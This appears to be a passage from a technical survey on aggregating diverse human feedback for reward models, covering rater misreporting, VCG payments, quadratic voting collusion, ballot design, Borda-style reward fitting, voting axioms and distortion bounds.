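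4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the emoji example, the weights on emoji are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the median is 0 and the lie has no effect. The median weight on accuracy is 1, and response A wins.

The guarantee requires the average features of the available policies to fill a hyperrectangle, which is a box with any number of dimensions. This means the developer must be able to set caution, length and tone independently. The best policy then pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction of its median weight, so raters in effect vote on each feature separately. A rater who wants more of a feature can't get it by claiming to want less, and exaggerating how much they want it doesn't change the median's direction.

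Features often conflict. For example, adding warnings makes an answer longer. Suppose a model can have either warnings or brevity but not both. Rater A values warnings at 1 and brevity at 4, rater B values them at 5 and 6, and rater C at 3 and 2. The median is 3 for warnings and 4 for brevity, so brevity wins. If rater C claims to value warnings at 5, the median for warnings rises to 5 and warnings win. Rater C gains a point, and total welfare falls from 12 to 9.

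When the assumption holds and the algorithm knows the reported weights exactly, honesty is always a best strategy. With estimated weights, an error can flip the sign of a median, so a lie may occasionally pay. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is limited to

gain from lying ≤ C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and C is an unspecified constant. The factor κ is large if the rater's comparisons say little about some of the policies that might result. Most guarantees in this field only require good data about the best policy. Here the data must cover every policy, because a false report could lead the algorithm to any of them.

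The second bound limits the loss of average welfare when raters are honest:

welfare loss ≤ C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and the second is the loss from estimating the weights. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second, so a developer with ten times as many raters needs about a hundred times as many comparisons from each to hold the second term steady. Collecting that many comparisons per rater is far from current practice. With 100 features and 25 comparisons per rater, √(d/n) is 2 before multiplying by k.

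The first term is also a problem, because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, for any population without extreme outliers. That is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in the running example. The median utility for medical caution stays at −1 and the average at 1.8 however many raters are added in the same proportions, so the algorithm would keep rejecting caution and the loss would never shrink. The bound therefore can't hold for lopsided populations, where strength of preference matters most. Allouah and colleagues' regularised median has the same weakness.

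### Charging raters for the harm they cause

Payments can preserve information about how strongly raters prefer an answer. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let raters divide 100 percent between the possible answers instead of choosing one. They illustrate the danger of misreporting with a rule that takes the lowest percentage anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100. All raters but one give the first answer 20 percent, and the last rater gives it 60. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 33 percent. By reporting 87 percent instead, the last rater can raise the result to the 60 percent they wanted, no matter how many others disagree. Averaging is less vulnerable to misreporting. With five raters, the average is 28 percent if everyone is honest, and the last rater could raise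 it to 36 at most.

Park and colleagues' remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which applies the principle behind quadratic prices and charges each rater for the harm that rater does to the others. The charge is how well the others would have done without the rater minus how well they do with the rater included, both measured by the others' own reports.

Suppose that a point in the running example is worth a dollar and that the group adopts medical caution if the reported amounts add up to more than zero. With one minority rater, the total is 6 − 3 = +3, so caution passes. The other three would have rejected it and lose $3 in total, so the minority rater pays $3 and still gains $3 overall. Claiming $60 wouldn't change the outcome or the charge. Someone who gained only $2 could get caution adopted by claiming $6, but would pay $3. The charge thus makes honesty the best strategy,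 and caution passes here although it fails under equal credits. The protection fails if raters collude. If all three majority raters claimed to lose $10 each, caution would fail and none of them would pay anything, because removing any one of their reports would still leave a negative total.

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share the cost of one fine-tuned model. They proved that without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying, for example by understating the value of the outputs it likes least. In their experiments with Llama-2 7B, two simulated groups wanted different things, such as harmlessness and humour. A group that exaggerated its size or polarised its reported preferences got a model it liked better, but its VCG charge rose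 by more than the benefit. Sun and colleagues also proved that if errors in measuring a group's rewards are small, any remaining gain from lying about them is small too, and might not be worth the effort of finding a good lie.

Their setting suits charges because the groups are customers, whereas ordinary raters are workers who expect to be paid. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or that a large AI company could use negative payments, but they did not test either on people. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that billing would be complicated. Exact charges for n groups require n extra training runs, because the developer has to train another model to find out how the others would have done without each group. Sun and colleagues propose using saved intermediate models, which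 weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can produce negative charges. Charges in dollars would also favour wealthier raters.

Other schemes pay raters more for honest work. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed bonuses and penalties that depend on how a rater's comparison fits with other people's. If everyone else is honest, honesty earns the most on average, and the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that such guarantees usually assume raters care only about their average payment, and offer a stricter version for people who also care about risk. These payments suit raters who want money, but a rater who cares about the model may accept a smaller bonus in return for more influence.

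The auction in *VickreyFeedback* is instead meant to save the developer money. The bidders are language models that sell responses. For each prompt, the developer buys the best two of four responses and pays both sellers at the rate for the second best. The simulation assumed that bids were honest. Each pair of responses cost more than usual, but on a small budget, a model trained on these pairs won more comparisons than one trained on ordinary data.

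### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan avoid payments by changing how much each rater counts. In every round, raters state the probability that one response is better than another. The developer releases the model, learns from customers which response was really better, and updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α · average squared error),

where α controls the size of the penalty. Squared errors reward honest probabilities. A rater who believes the chance is 70 percent and says so expects a squared error of 0.21, while claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. In simulations with artificial raters, the most accurate ones gained relative weight over time, and the method's average disadvantage compared with the best single rater shrank towards zero.

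Honesty is the best strategy here only if raters want as much weight as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that real raters care about the final policy, and such a rater might give up some weight to get their way on an important question. The method also needs a correct answer for every comparison. Suppose 60 percent of customers prefer blunt medical answers and 40 percent prefer cautious ones, and each rater reports their own preference with certainty. The average squared error is then 0.6 for a minority rater and 0.4 for a majority rater. With α = 0.5, the minority rater has about a quarter of a majority rater's weight after ten rounds, despite being honest every time. The method therefore suits questions of fact, but it would silence a minority on questions of preference.

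### Evidence from platforms and paid raters

Public leaderboards are a useful place to look for manipulation because companies have a commercial interest in the results. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, much as developers fit reward models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used historical votes to simulate attacks on it. Moving one of the top five models to another place in the top five took about 160 to 3,800 dishonest votes, although these models had roughly 15,000 to 78,000 votes each. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) replayed about 1.7 million votes and found that adding hundreds more could improve a model's rank.

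Both studies measured what an attacker could do, not how often anyone does it. When the first appeared, in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempts. It already limited how fast users could vote and screened for bots and suspicious accounts, and it was adding logins and further checks. Anyone can use the thumbs-up buttons in a public chatbot, so they have a similar weakness. Hao and Duan's examples of strategic reporting come from other fields, such as users who give extreme ratings to shift an average and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain.

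Paid raters usually have less reason to lie. A contractor who labels a few dozen comparisons has little effect on the final model and may never use it, so carelessness is the more likely problem. In an experiment for *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 annotators each judged nine pairs of responses. Two were check questions, and annotators received a bonus only if they got both right. Those who did were also more accurate on the other seven. Checks that looked like ordinary questions separated good annotators from poor ones better than checks that told people which response to select. Neither kind would expose a strategic rater, who could answer both checks correctly and still give false labels on the questions that matter to them.

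## Misreporting, collusion and ballot design under a budget

A fixed budget stops raters from exaggerating everything at once, but they can still misstate which questions matter to them. With one minority rater in the running example, honest ballots defeat caution by 10 votes to 8.6. A minority rater who knew how the others had voted would do better to feign indifference to length and tone and put all 100 credits on caution. The vote would then tie at 10 each, and a coin toss would give the rater an expected gain of 3 points. The rater would lose nothing on length and tone, because the majority's votes decide both.

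This lie raises expected welfare here because caution adds 3 points to the total. A rater who gained only 2 points from caution could force the same tie, even though caution would then lower the total by 1 point.

### Questions that seem settled

With a fixed budget, the votes a rater casts on a question are proportional to their stake in it multiplied by its pivotality. Suppose the two minority raters think caution is bound to lose, and put its pivotality at a tenth of that of the other questions. Their stake of 6 then counts as 0.6, and they cast 1.6 votes each for caution instead of 8.6. The majority raters still cast a total of 10 against it, so caution loses by 6.7 votes instead of winning by 7.1. The result seems to confirm the minority's belief, so they have no reason to vote differently next time.

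Yet one minority rater who knew the other ballots could still have passed caution alone by spending 70 credits on it. The damage also depends on only one side doubting that its votes on caution will matter. If the majority raters had also put the pivotality of caution at a tenth, they would have cast 0.35 votes each against it, and caution would have won by 2.2.

In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) used approximations instead of full proofs to study large electorates that buy votes with money. In these electorates, the bias tends to help the side that expects to lose. Voters treat their own preference as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's, so opponents of a popular proposal expect a closer race than its supporters do, and buy more votes. The bias limits itself because it would reverse if the underdog became the favourite. Inefficiency never exceeded 5 percent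 in Weyl's examples. In one modelled on California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage, it was 4 percent, compared with 47 percent under one person, one vote.

Voters may also misjudge pivotality at random. Suppose the average utility in a large population is zero, and let s be the standard deviation of voters' misjudgements, relative to their average estimate. On the scale where a coin toss scores ½, Weyl's approximation for the inefficiency is

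½ − 1 / (2√(1 + s²)).

At s = 0.5 this is about 5 percent, roughly half of what majority voting loses when utilities follow a bell curve. But the formula assumes that errors are independent of preferences, whereas in the running example only the minority is discouraged.

Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that voters calculate like this. They expect social and psychological forces to determine most votes, so that behaviour would show few of the features that equilibrium theory predicts. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* adds that when voters are uncertain, quadratic prices can do worse than linear ones, because the rising price discourages well-informed voters from putting enough weight behind what they know.

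The simplest remedy is to hide the tallies until everyone has voted. A developer who recruits raters can do this almost for free, and can also tell them to treat all questions as equally close. But raters then can't correct a mistaken guess about how close a question is, and they may still guess from earlier rounds. Hidden tallies also rule out schemes like Hylland and Zeckhauser's, in which people adjust their requests after seeing the total.

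Refunds to the losing side would make it cheaper to support a doubtful cause. Macías (2024) proposes a version of storable votes in which only votes for the winning option are used up, and are then redistributed. Applied to quadratic credits, and if raters can spend refunds later, the same idea makes votes proportional to

p_k · u_k / q_k,

where q_k is the rater's estimate of the chance that their side wins question k. If the minority raters put both p and q for caution at a tenth of their values for the other questions, the two cancel, and the raters again weigh caution by its full stake. The cost falls on likely winners. A rater who is sure of winning expects to pay in full for votes that will hardly matter, so refunds understate support for popular proposals. They also need several rounds with the same people, which makes them useless for a single ballot.

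Training a reward model on average votes reduces the problem without refunds, because each vote moves the reward gap a little even if it doesn't change which side wins. Under the formula for the trained policy, a small change in the gap has an effect proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the policy gives one of the two responses. A question at 90 to 10 therefore has about a third of the pivotality of an even one, instead of almost none.

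### Duplicate accounts and vote trading

On a single question, one account can buy 10 votes with 100 credits. If those credits are split evenly over four accounts, each can buy 5 votes, for a total of 20. If each account has its own 100 credits, the four can cast 40. In the running example, caution loses by 1.4 votes, but it wins by 7.1 if a lone minority rater registers twice.

People with separate accounts can get a similar advantage by trading votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters who each care about a different project. Alone, each can give their project 10 votes. If each spends half their credits on the other's project, both projects get 14.1 votes, or √2 times as many. With n such voters and n projects, the factor is √n.

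The blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argues that quadratic prices reward voting blocs more than ordinary elections do, because a bloc also has a stronger interest in buying votes, and that this advantage grows with the bloc's size. A commenter replies that ordinary elections reward blocs more. If v votes cost v^a, splitting a fixed sum over n accounts multiplies the votes it buys by n^(1 − 1/a). With four accounts, the number of votes stays the same under linear prices (a = 1), doubles under quadratic prices (a = 2), and approaches four times as many as a grows without limit, the case closest to one person, one vote. The commenter is right about splitting a fixed sum. The post's argument is about the incentive to buy more votes, which matters less under a fixed budget because everyone already spends all their credits.

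Georgescu and colleagues give a stricter definition of successful collusion. A group's collusion is strictly beneficial if it meets three conditions:

- The group's total vote for every option stays the same.
- No member pays more than before.
- At least one member pays less.

If some members of a group vote for an option and others vote against it, the group can always get the same total with fewer credits, because opposing votes cancel. For example, five voters who cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option use 157 credits to reach a total of 3. They can reach the same total with 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 votes, which uses 5 credits.

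When all votes for each option point the same way, members can swap votes instead. If one rater casts 5 votes for option A and 1 for option B, and another does the reverse, both can cast 3 and 3. Each then spends 18 credits instead of 26, and the totals don't change. For larger groups, Georgescu and colleagues look for loops, such as one voter giving A more votes than B, another giving B more than C, and a third giving C more than A. If any of these gaps exceeds one vote, the three can gain by swapping. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they expect nearly every real election to contain such a loop.

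Under a fixed budget, saved credits are useful only if the group spends them on something else. Suppose one majority rater and one minority rater in the running example cancel their opposing votes on caution and length. This frees 41 of the majority rater's credits and 54 of the minority rater's, which they could spend on any other question they agree about. The harm to outsiders starts when they spend these credits, because the totals then change. The two minority raters have no opposing votes to cancel with each other, since their ballots are identical.

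Weyl estimated how large a conspiracy must be to spoil a California-wide vote in which people buy votes with money. If nobody suspects anything, three to seven extreme voters acting together might be enough. If every member must also prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it, the group needs nearly 100, and if the public expects collusion, about 1,000. One person could do serious damage by posing as one or two dozen voters, but would need hundreds of thousands of identities if others anticipated the fraud. In this model, the public defends itself by buying more votes when a tie looks more likely. The reassuring figures don't carry over to small rater pools, because raters with fixed budgets can only move credits from other questions and a panel of a few dozen is too small to absorb the effect.

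Some vote trading is also benign. When there is one minority rater, a majority rater could agree to drop their 3.3 votes against caution in return for a favour worth between 1 and 6 points. Caution would then pass by 1.9 votes, and total welfare would rise by 3 points, although the other two majority raters would each lose a point. In the LessWrong discussion *quadratic voting and collusion*, one participant distinguishes open coalitions from secret deals meant to cheat. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) suggests that collusion can't be avoided in voting and compares it to forming a political party.

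Identity checks are the remedy for duplicate accounts, but they cause delay and some loss of privacy. Developers who hire raters usually have to know whom they are paying anyway, so the checks add little burden, though a worker might still share or borrow an account.

To deter vote buying, Georgescu and colleagues recommend ballots so secret that voters can't prove how they voted. A buyer then can't tell whether the seller kept the bargain. This secrecy makes public auditing harder. A developer needs the ballots for training but can hide each rater's ballot and identity from the other raters. Someone working at home could still photograph the screen to prove their vote, so high-stakes ballots may need a supervised room.

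### Giving up on a favourite

On a yes-or-no question, a rater has no reason to vote for the side they oppose unless they have made a deal. But when several options compete for one place, a rater may do better by giving more votes to their second choice than to their favourite. Voting theorists call this favourite betrayal.

Georgescu and colleagues give an example with three options, A, B and C, which a voter values at 0, 900 and 910. Everyone else's votes add up to 10 for A, 7 for B and −100 for C. The voter's favourite, C, cannot win. With 16 credits, the voter can cast four votes for B, which then beats A by 11 to 10.

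Georgescu and colleagues attribute the other votes to a single person, whose 16 credits wouldn't cover them, but a larger group could produce the same totals. The voter can also avoid the betrayal by casting two votes against A, two for B and two for C, which uses only 12 credits and still elects B, by 9 to 8. Favourite betrayal is a problem of tight budgets as well as hopeless favourites, because with 8 credits and whole votes, the only ballot that elects B is two votes against A and two for B, which leaves nothing for C.

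Expectations can make the problem worse. Suppose raters choose one of four writing styles, and everyone expects the contest to come down to two that most of them dislike. Each rater spends credits on stopping whichever of those two they like less. A style that nearly everyone prefers then gets few votes, and the contest does come down to the two disliked styles.

Hiding the tallies helps here too, since raters need to know which options are hopeless to vote strategically. A developer can also replace the contest with separate yes-or-no questions, but the answers might then conflict, as when raters approve two incompatible styles.

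If a developer has good estimates of raters' utilities, it could check after the vote whether the ballots form a Nash equilibrium or whether some voter could have gained by changing theirs. Trying every possible ballot would take far too long, because the number of ballots grows exponentially with the number of options. Georgescu and colleagues found a method whose running time grows only polynomially. For each voter, it works as follows:

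1. Choose a target for the winning total. A voter with B credits can change any total by at most √B votes, so only targets within that distance of the current leader need checking.
2. For each option, calculate the cost of raising or lowering it to a winning total, and the cost of keeping it below that total.
3. Go through the options one by one, recording the best utility the voter can reach for each amount spent and each number of tied winners.
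4. Compare the best result with the one the voter already has.

The work per voter is proportional to the square of the number of options, multiplied by B^1.5. With 20 options and 100 credits, that is about 400,000 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. The check requires everyone's true utilities, which the vote was supposed to reveal, and it doesn't show how voters would reach an equilibrium.

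In the running example, honest ballots are an equilibrium when there are two minority raters, because nobody can reverse a result they dislike. They aren't an equilibrium with one minority rater, who can force a tie on caution.

### Splitting, bundling and decoys

The design of the ballot can change the result even if every rater is honest. The table shows the margin for caution when all questions seem equally close. In the second row, the organiser splits caution into three equal parts, such as advice on medicines, diet and exercise. In the third, the organiser adds a proposal to remove warnings about dangerous drug interactions, which would leave each minority rater 12 points worse off and which the majority doesn't care about. In the last, the organiser combines caution and a warmer tone into a single proposal.

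| Ballot | Two minority raters | One minority rater |
|---|---|---|
| Caution, length and tone | +7.1 | −1.4 |
| Caution split into three questions | +4.5 on each | +0.5 on each |
| Decoy about drug interactions added | −1.4 | −5.7 |
| Caution and tone bundled | +32.9 | +23.2 |

Splitting the question helps a lone minority rater because the credits needed for each extra vote start low again on every new question. That rater's total votes for caution rise from 8.6 to 12, while the majority's votes against it rise only from 10 to 10.4. The decoy has the opposite effect, because each minority rater spends about 75 credits on defeating a proposal that nobody supports and has too few left to save caution. Bundling caution with a warmer tone removes the conflict, because the majority likes the warmer tone more than it dislikes the warnings.

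The decoy depends on the minority raters not knowing that the majority is indifferent. If they knew, they could ignore the decoy. Hidden tallies protect against other kinds of manipulation, but they make it harder for the minority raters to find this out.

*Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) models a narrower problem. A committee votes on a known list of proposals one after another, and each member has one bonus vote. The chair chooses the order, which mainly serves as a signal to the other members rather than a way to exhaust their bonus votes before the chair's favourite proposal comes up. For instance, if the chair is known never to start with their top priority, the others can tell that the chair's bonus vote won't go to the first proposal. They avoid competing with that vote on later proposals, and the chair gains a little. The effect on total welfare was very small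 in every case Casella calculated. Laboratory subjects mostly missed the signals but still earned about what the theory predicted.

That result eases concern about the order of proposals, but order hardly matters if raters see the whole list at once. The chair in this model can't add, split or merge proposals. Casella left control of the agenda's content to future work but suggested that the findings might carry over. The table gives a reason to doubt this. Casella's model assumes that members' preferences are independent of one another, so it has no lasting minority whose budget a decoy could use up.

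Drawing each rater's questions at random from a large pool makes it harder to aim a decoy at a particular group, but it also makes votes from different batches harder to compare. Someone can still get more variants of one question onto the ballots by filling the pool with them.

A developer that recruits the raters normally also writes the questions, so its own influence, which may be unintentional, is a bigger worry than manipulation by raters. A company that splits medical caution into three issues but treats tone as one affects the result before anyone votes. It could publish a rule for what counts as one question before collecting votes, or let an outside group draft the ballot. Either would slow the process, and neither would produce a single correct way to divide the issues.

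### Rationing strong reports over many decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) makes the best theoretical case for budgets. Its mechanism limits how often each person may make each report, instead of charging for votes. In the simplest example, two people face two yes-or-no decisions, and each person's utility from a "yes" on each decision is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. If they voted on each decision separately and could state how much they cared, both would always claim a strength of 2, so the organiser could do no better than a plain vote with a coin toss to break ties.

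The linked scheme requires each person to report a stake of 2 on one decision and 1 on the other, and whoever reports the larger stake wins a disagreement. People whose stakes differ can't exaggerate one without understating the other, so they have every reason to be honest. People whose stakes are equal can choose at random where to report the 2. When the two people disagree and one cares more, the chance of a wrong decision falls from one half to one quarter. Giving each person three votes and requiring at least one on each decision has the same effect, so the scheme is closely related to storable votes.

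With K similar decisions, each person must use every possible report about as often as it is expected to occur. If 20 percent of someone's stakes are expected to be strong, that person must report a strong stake on 20 percent of the decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as K grows, the share of wrong decisions approaches zero in an equilibrium where people are as honest as their quotas allow. People who report this way also get close to their intended average utility whatever the others do. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the published definition of approximate honesty, but the theorem stands. The theorem doesn't conflict with the 1/k limit on strategyproof methods, because honesty is only nearly optimal here, and only under assumptions about how preferences are distributed.

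Those assumptions are demanding, because the organiser must know how often each person has strong or weak preferences, and preferences must be independent between people and between decisions. A quota reveals which questions matter most to a person, but the organiser must rely on prior knowledge to judge whether that person has more at stake than others. If some questions are known to be more closely contested than others, raters also have a reason to save their strong reports for those, just as they do with credits.

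With three or more people, some can also collude by coordinating their reports while still meeting their quotas. Jackson and Sonnenschein's remedy tests whether people's joint reports look like those of independent, honest people, and replaces suspicious reports with random ones. The possible gain from collusion then vanishes as the number of decisions grows. But the two minority raters in the running example have the same illness and the same preferences, so their honest reports would match on every question, and the test could wrongly flag them as collusion.

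A developer could still use the quota without the test. For example, it might let raters judging 50 comparisons mark only ten as "much better". This would be easier to explain than quadratic prices and would fit existing grading scales. It would work best with large random batches, because a rater whose batch contained 20 important comparisons would have to understate half of them.

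## Which voting axioms and welfare guarantees the aggregated reward meets

Voting theorists judge a voting rule by how much welfare it can lose and by whether it satisfies certain axioms, which are conditions its results should always meet. A reward model's scores rank the responses to a prompt, so both tests apply to it.

### Why standard training ranks responses by Borda count

For a single prompt, let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer response y to response z. Suppose the developer draws the responses to compare at random from a pool. The Borda score of y is then the chance that it beats a response z drawn from that pool:

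Borda(y) = average over z of P(y, z),

where a response drawn against itself counts as ½. If raters rank every response and the pool contains each one equally often, this gives the same order as the usual Borda points.

Halpern and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by this score under two conditions. The developer must know every P(y, z), which would take unlimited labels, and the reward model must be free to give each response any score. When r(y) rises slightly, the loss changes in proportion to

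average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), and r(y) is the only part that differs between responses, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published the last equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

Borda and majority rule can pick different winners. Suppose five raters rank three answers to a medical question. A is blunt, B adds one warning, and C adds a long list of warnings. Three raters prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to C to A.

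| Answer | Head-to-head results | Borda points | Fitted reward, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt | beats B 3–2, beats C 3–2 | 6 | 0 |
| B, one warning | loses to A 2–3, beats C 5–0 | 7 | +0.31 |
| C, many warnings | loses to A 2–3, loses to B 0–5 | 2 | −1.24 |

A majority ranks response A first, but the reward model scores the compromise response, B, higher. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses and that critics fault it for favouring bland ones.

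The result also depends on the makeup of the pool. If C makes up a share w of it, B's Borda score minus A's is 0.5w − 0.1, so B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. All five raters prefer B to C, yet how often the developer samples C determines whether B beats A. This matters in practice because language models often produce many near-copies of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

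Some developers collect several labels per comparison and keep only the majority's choice. Training on those labels ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins because it beats both others.

### Unanimous and majority preferences

Pareto optimality requires a response to score higher than another if every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to reproduce all the majority preferences whenever they form a consistent order. In the example, majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, which gives the order A, B, C. The fitted reward puts B first, so it fails pairwise majority consistency. It satisfies Pareto optimality, as Borda always does when every response can have its own score.

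Actual reward models don't have that freedom, because they must also score responses that no rater has seen. The simplest ones score a response with a weighted sum of its features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting such a linear reward can violate both axioms. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses, and it holds even when the raters' own preferences are linear in the same features.

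A version of their construction illustrates the failure. Two raters value bluntness and detail equally, while a third dislikes bluntness and doesn't care about detail. All three compare responses K, L and M. The developer fits a reward to their comparisons, then uses it to score a new response, N.

| Response | Bluntness | Detail | Value to each of two raters | Value to the third rater | Fitted reward |
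|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N, not in the training data | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.47 |

The raters split 2–1 in the same direction on every training pair, so the loss is smallest when the gap between K and L equals the gap between L and M. Detail differs between L and M but not between K and L, so any weight on it would make the gaps unequal. The fitted reward therefore gives detail no weight and scores N below M, although all three raters prefer N to M.

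Ge and colleagues proved that the reward can misorder a pair of responses on which everyone agrees, even when that pair is in the training data. Their proof adds slightly altered copies of the original responses. Comparisons between near-identical responses hardly affect the loss, so the weights barely change and the error is not corrected.

Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule based solely on majority preferences guarantees Pareto optimality. Their own rule satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response that beats the most others by majority vote, among those that some linear reward could put there while respecting every unanimous preference.

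### Larger models, better data and slack

Making a reward model more flexible does not guarantee that it avoids Pareto failures. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that these failures remain possible for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. But their counterexamples grow with the model. Eight responses are enough for polynomials of degree two, while the construction for a network of width 100 needs about 1.5 million carefully placed responses. The theorem therefore does not show that large reward models often have Pareto failures.

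Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with the training data. They represent each comparison as a vector, the difference between the two responses' features. Longer vectors and more common directions have more influence on the fit. If the vectors cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality as long as at least two voters differ. Even coverage alone is not enough. A developer can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering hundreds of dimensions evenly could take a lot of extra data.

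Pairwise majority consistency still fails with this ideal data, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the axiom is desirable. If 51 percent of votes favour one direction and 49 percent another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the 51 percent completely, and a shift of two points would reverse the result. A developer might prefer a reward between the two directions.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) instead lets each response's score depart from the linear formula by a small correction, called slack. The method minimises the total slack needed to put every unanimous and majority preference in the right order, after dropping some majority preferences if they form a cycle. A solution always exists, because enough slack can produce any ranking. But a new response has no slack, so only the linear part is useful after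 training. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong.

The test of the linear part used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. In this data, groups of five people ranked four statements. Each trial used 500 questions.

| Preferences in the wrong order | Linear Bradley–Terry | Second slack method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |
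| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |

The paper calls the overall improvement a "16.12% reduction", but it is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or about 92 percent. The method also took 12 minutes instead of 50. These numbers measure how well a reward with 768 features fits at most 3,000 pairs, so they are weak evidence of how it would rank new statements. They do suggest that in ordinary data, unanimous preferences seldom come out in the wrong order, while majority preferences often do.

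### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Axioms about rankings don't measure how much a wrong choice reduces welfare. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured this loss by distortion, defining welfare as average utility. A method with a distortion of 5 always achieves at least a fifth of the best possible welfare.

In their model, each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability

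σ(β · [u(x) − u(y)]).

Here β describes how consistently people choose and is unrelated to the β in the formula for the trained policy. When one response is worth 1 to a person and the other 0, that person picks the first 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 99.3 percent of the time at β = 5.

Some welfare loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible responses. One is worth 1 to a fifth of the people and nothing to the rest. Every other response is worth 0.1 to the other four fifths and nothing to the first group. All the responses win almost exactly half their comparisons, so a method can't use win rates to tell which one is special. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. A method that has to guess will usually pick one of the others and get only 40% of the welfare it could have.

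The table shows the bounds for unlimited data, with c = (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). RLHF and DPO share a row because they are equivalent in this model.

| Method | Distortion | At β = 1 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least βc/2 | 1.08 | 2.53 |
| Nash learning | exactly βc/2 | 1.08 | 2.53 |
| RLHF and DPO, free to move any distance from the starting model | at most (βc/2)² | 1.17 | 6.42 |
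| Borda count on full rankings | at most βc | 2.16 | 5.07 |
| RLHF and DPO, with limited drift from the starting model | can grow exponentially with β | – | – |

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves the Borda bound in the fourth row. This bound improves on the older squared bound only when β is above about 3.8, so the squared bound is stronger at β = 1. It also assumes that each response is compared with every other equally often. For large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β, so the new bound is nearly exact and Borda's worst case is about twice that of Nash learning. The paper proves the same upper bound for the Copeland rule, so following majorities loses about as much welfare in the worst case as Borda does.

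RLHF does much worse when training has to stay near the starting model, as it does in practice. Let β be 5, and suppose 97 percent of people value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 3 percent value only b, at 1. On average, a is worth 0.194 and b is worth 0.03. But b beats c in 3.6 percent of comparisons, while a beats c in 3.2 percent, because b's few supporters nearly always choose it. If the developer samples c 200 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c dominate the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a. If the starting model also almost never produces c, training can only shift between a and b, so it ends up at b and loses more than five sixths of the available welfare. Gölz and colleagues proved that such losses can grow exponentially with β, and that they have no finite bound if the developer may choose pairs in any pattern. The example requires the responses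 sampled for comparison to be very different from those the starting model produces. It is an open question how large the loss can get when they match.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem because it doesn't reduce comparisons to a single score per response. It looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy. For a single prompt with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, this is the same as an old voting rule called the maximal lottery, which picks a response at random with probabilities chosen to meet that standard. In practice, the model trains against versions of itself.

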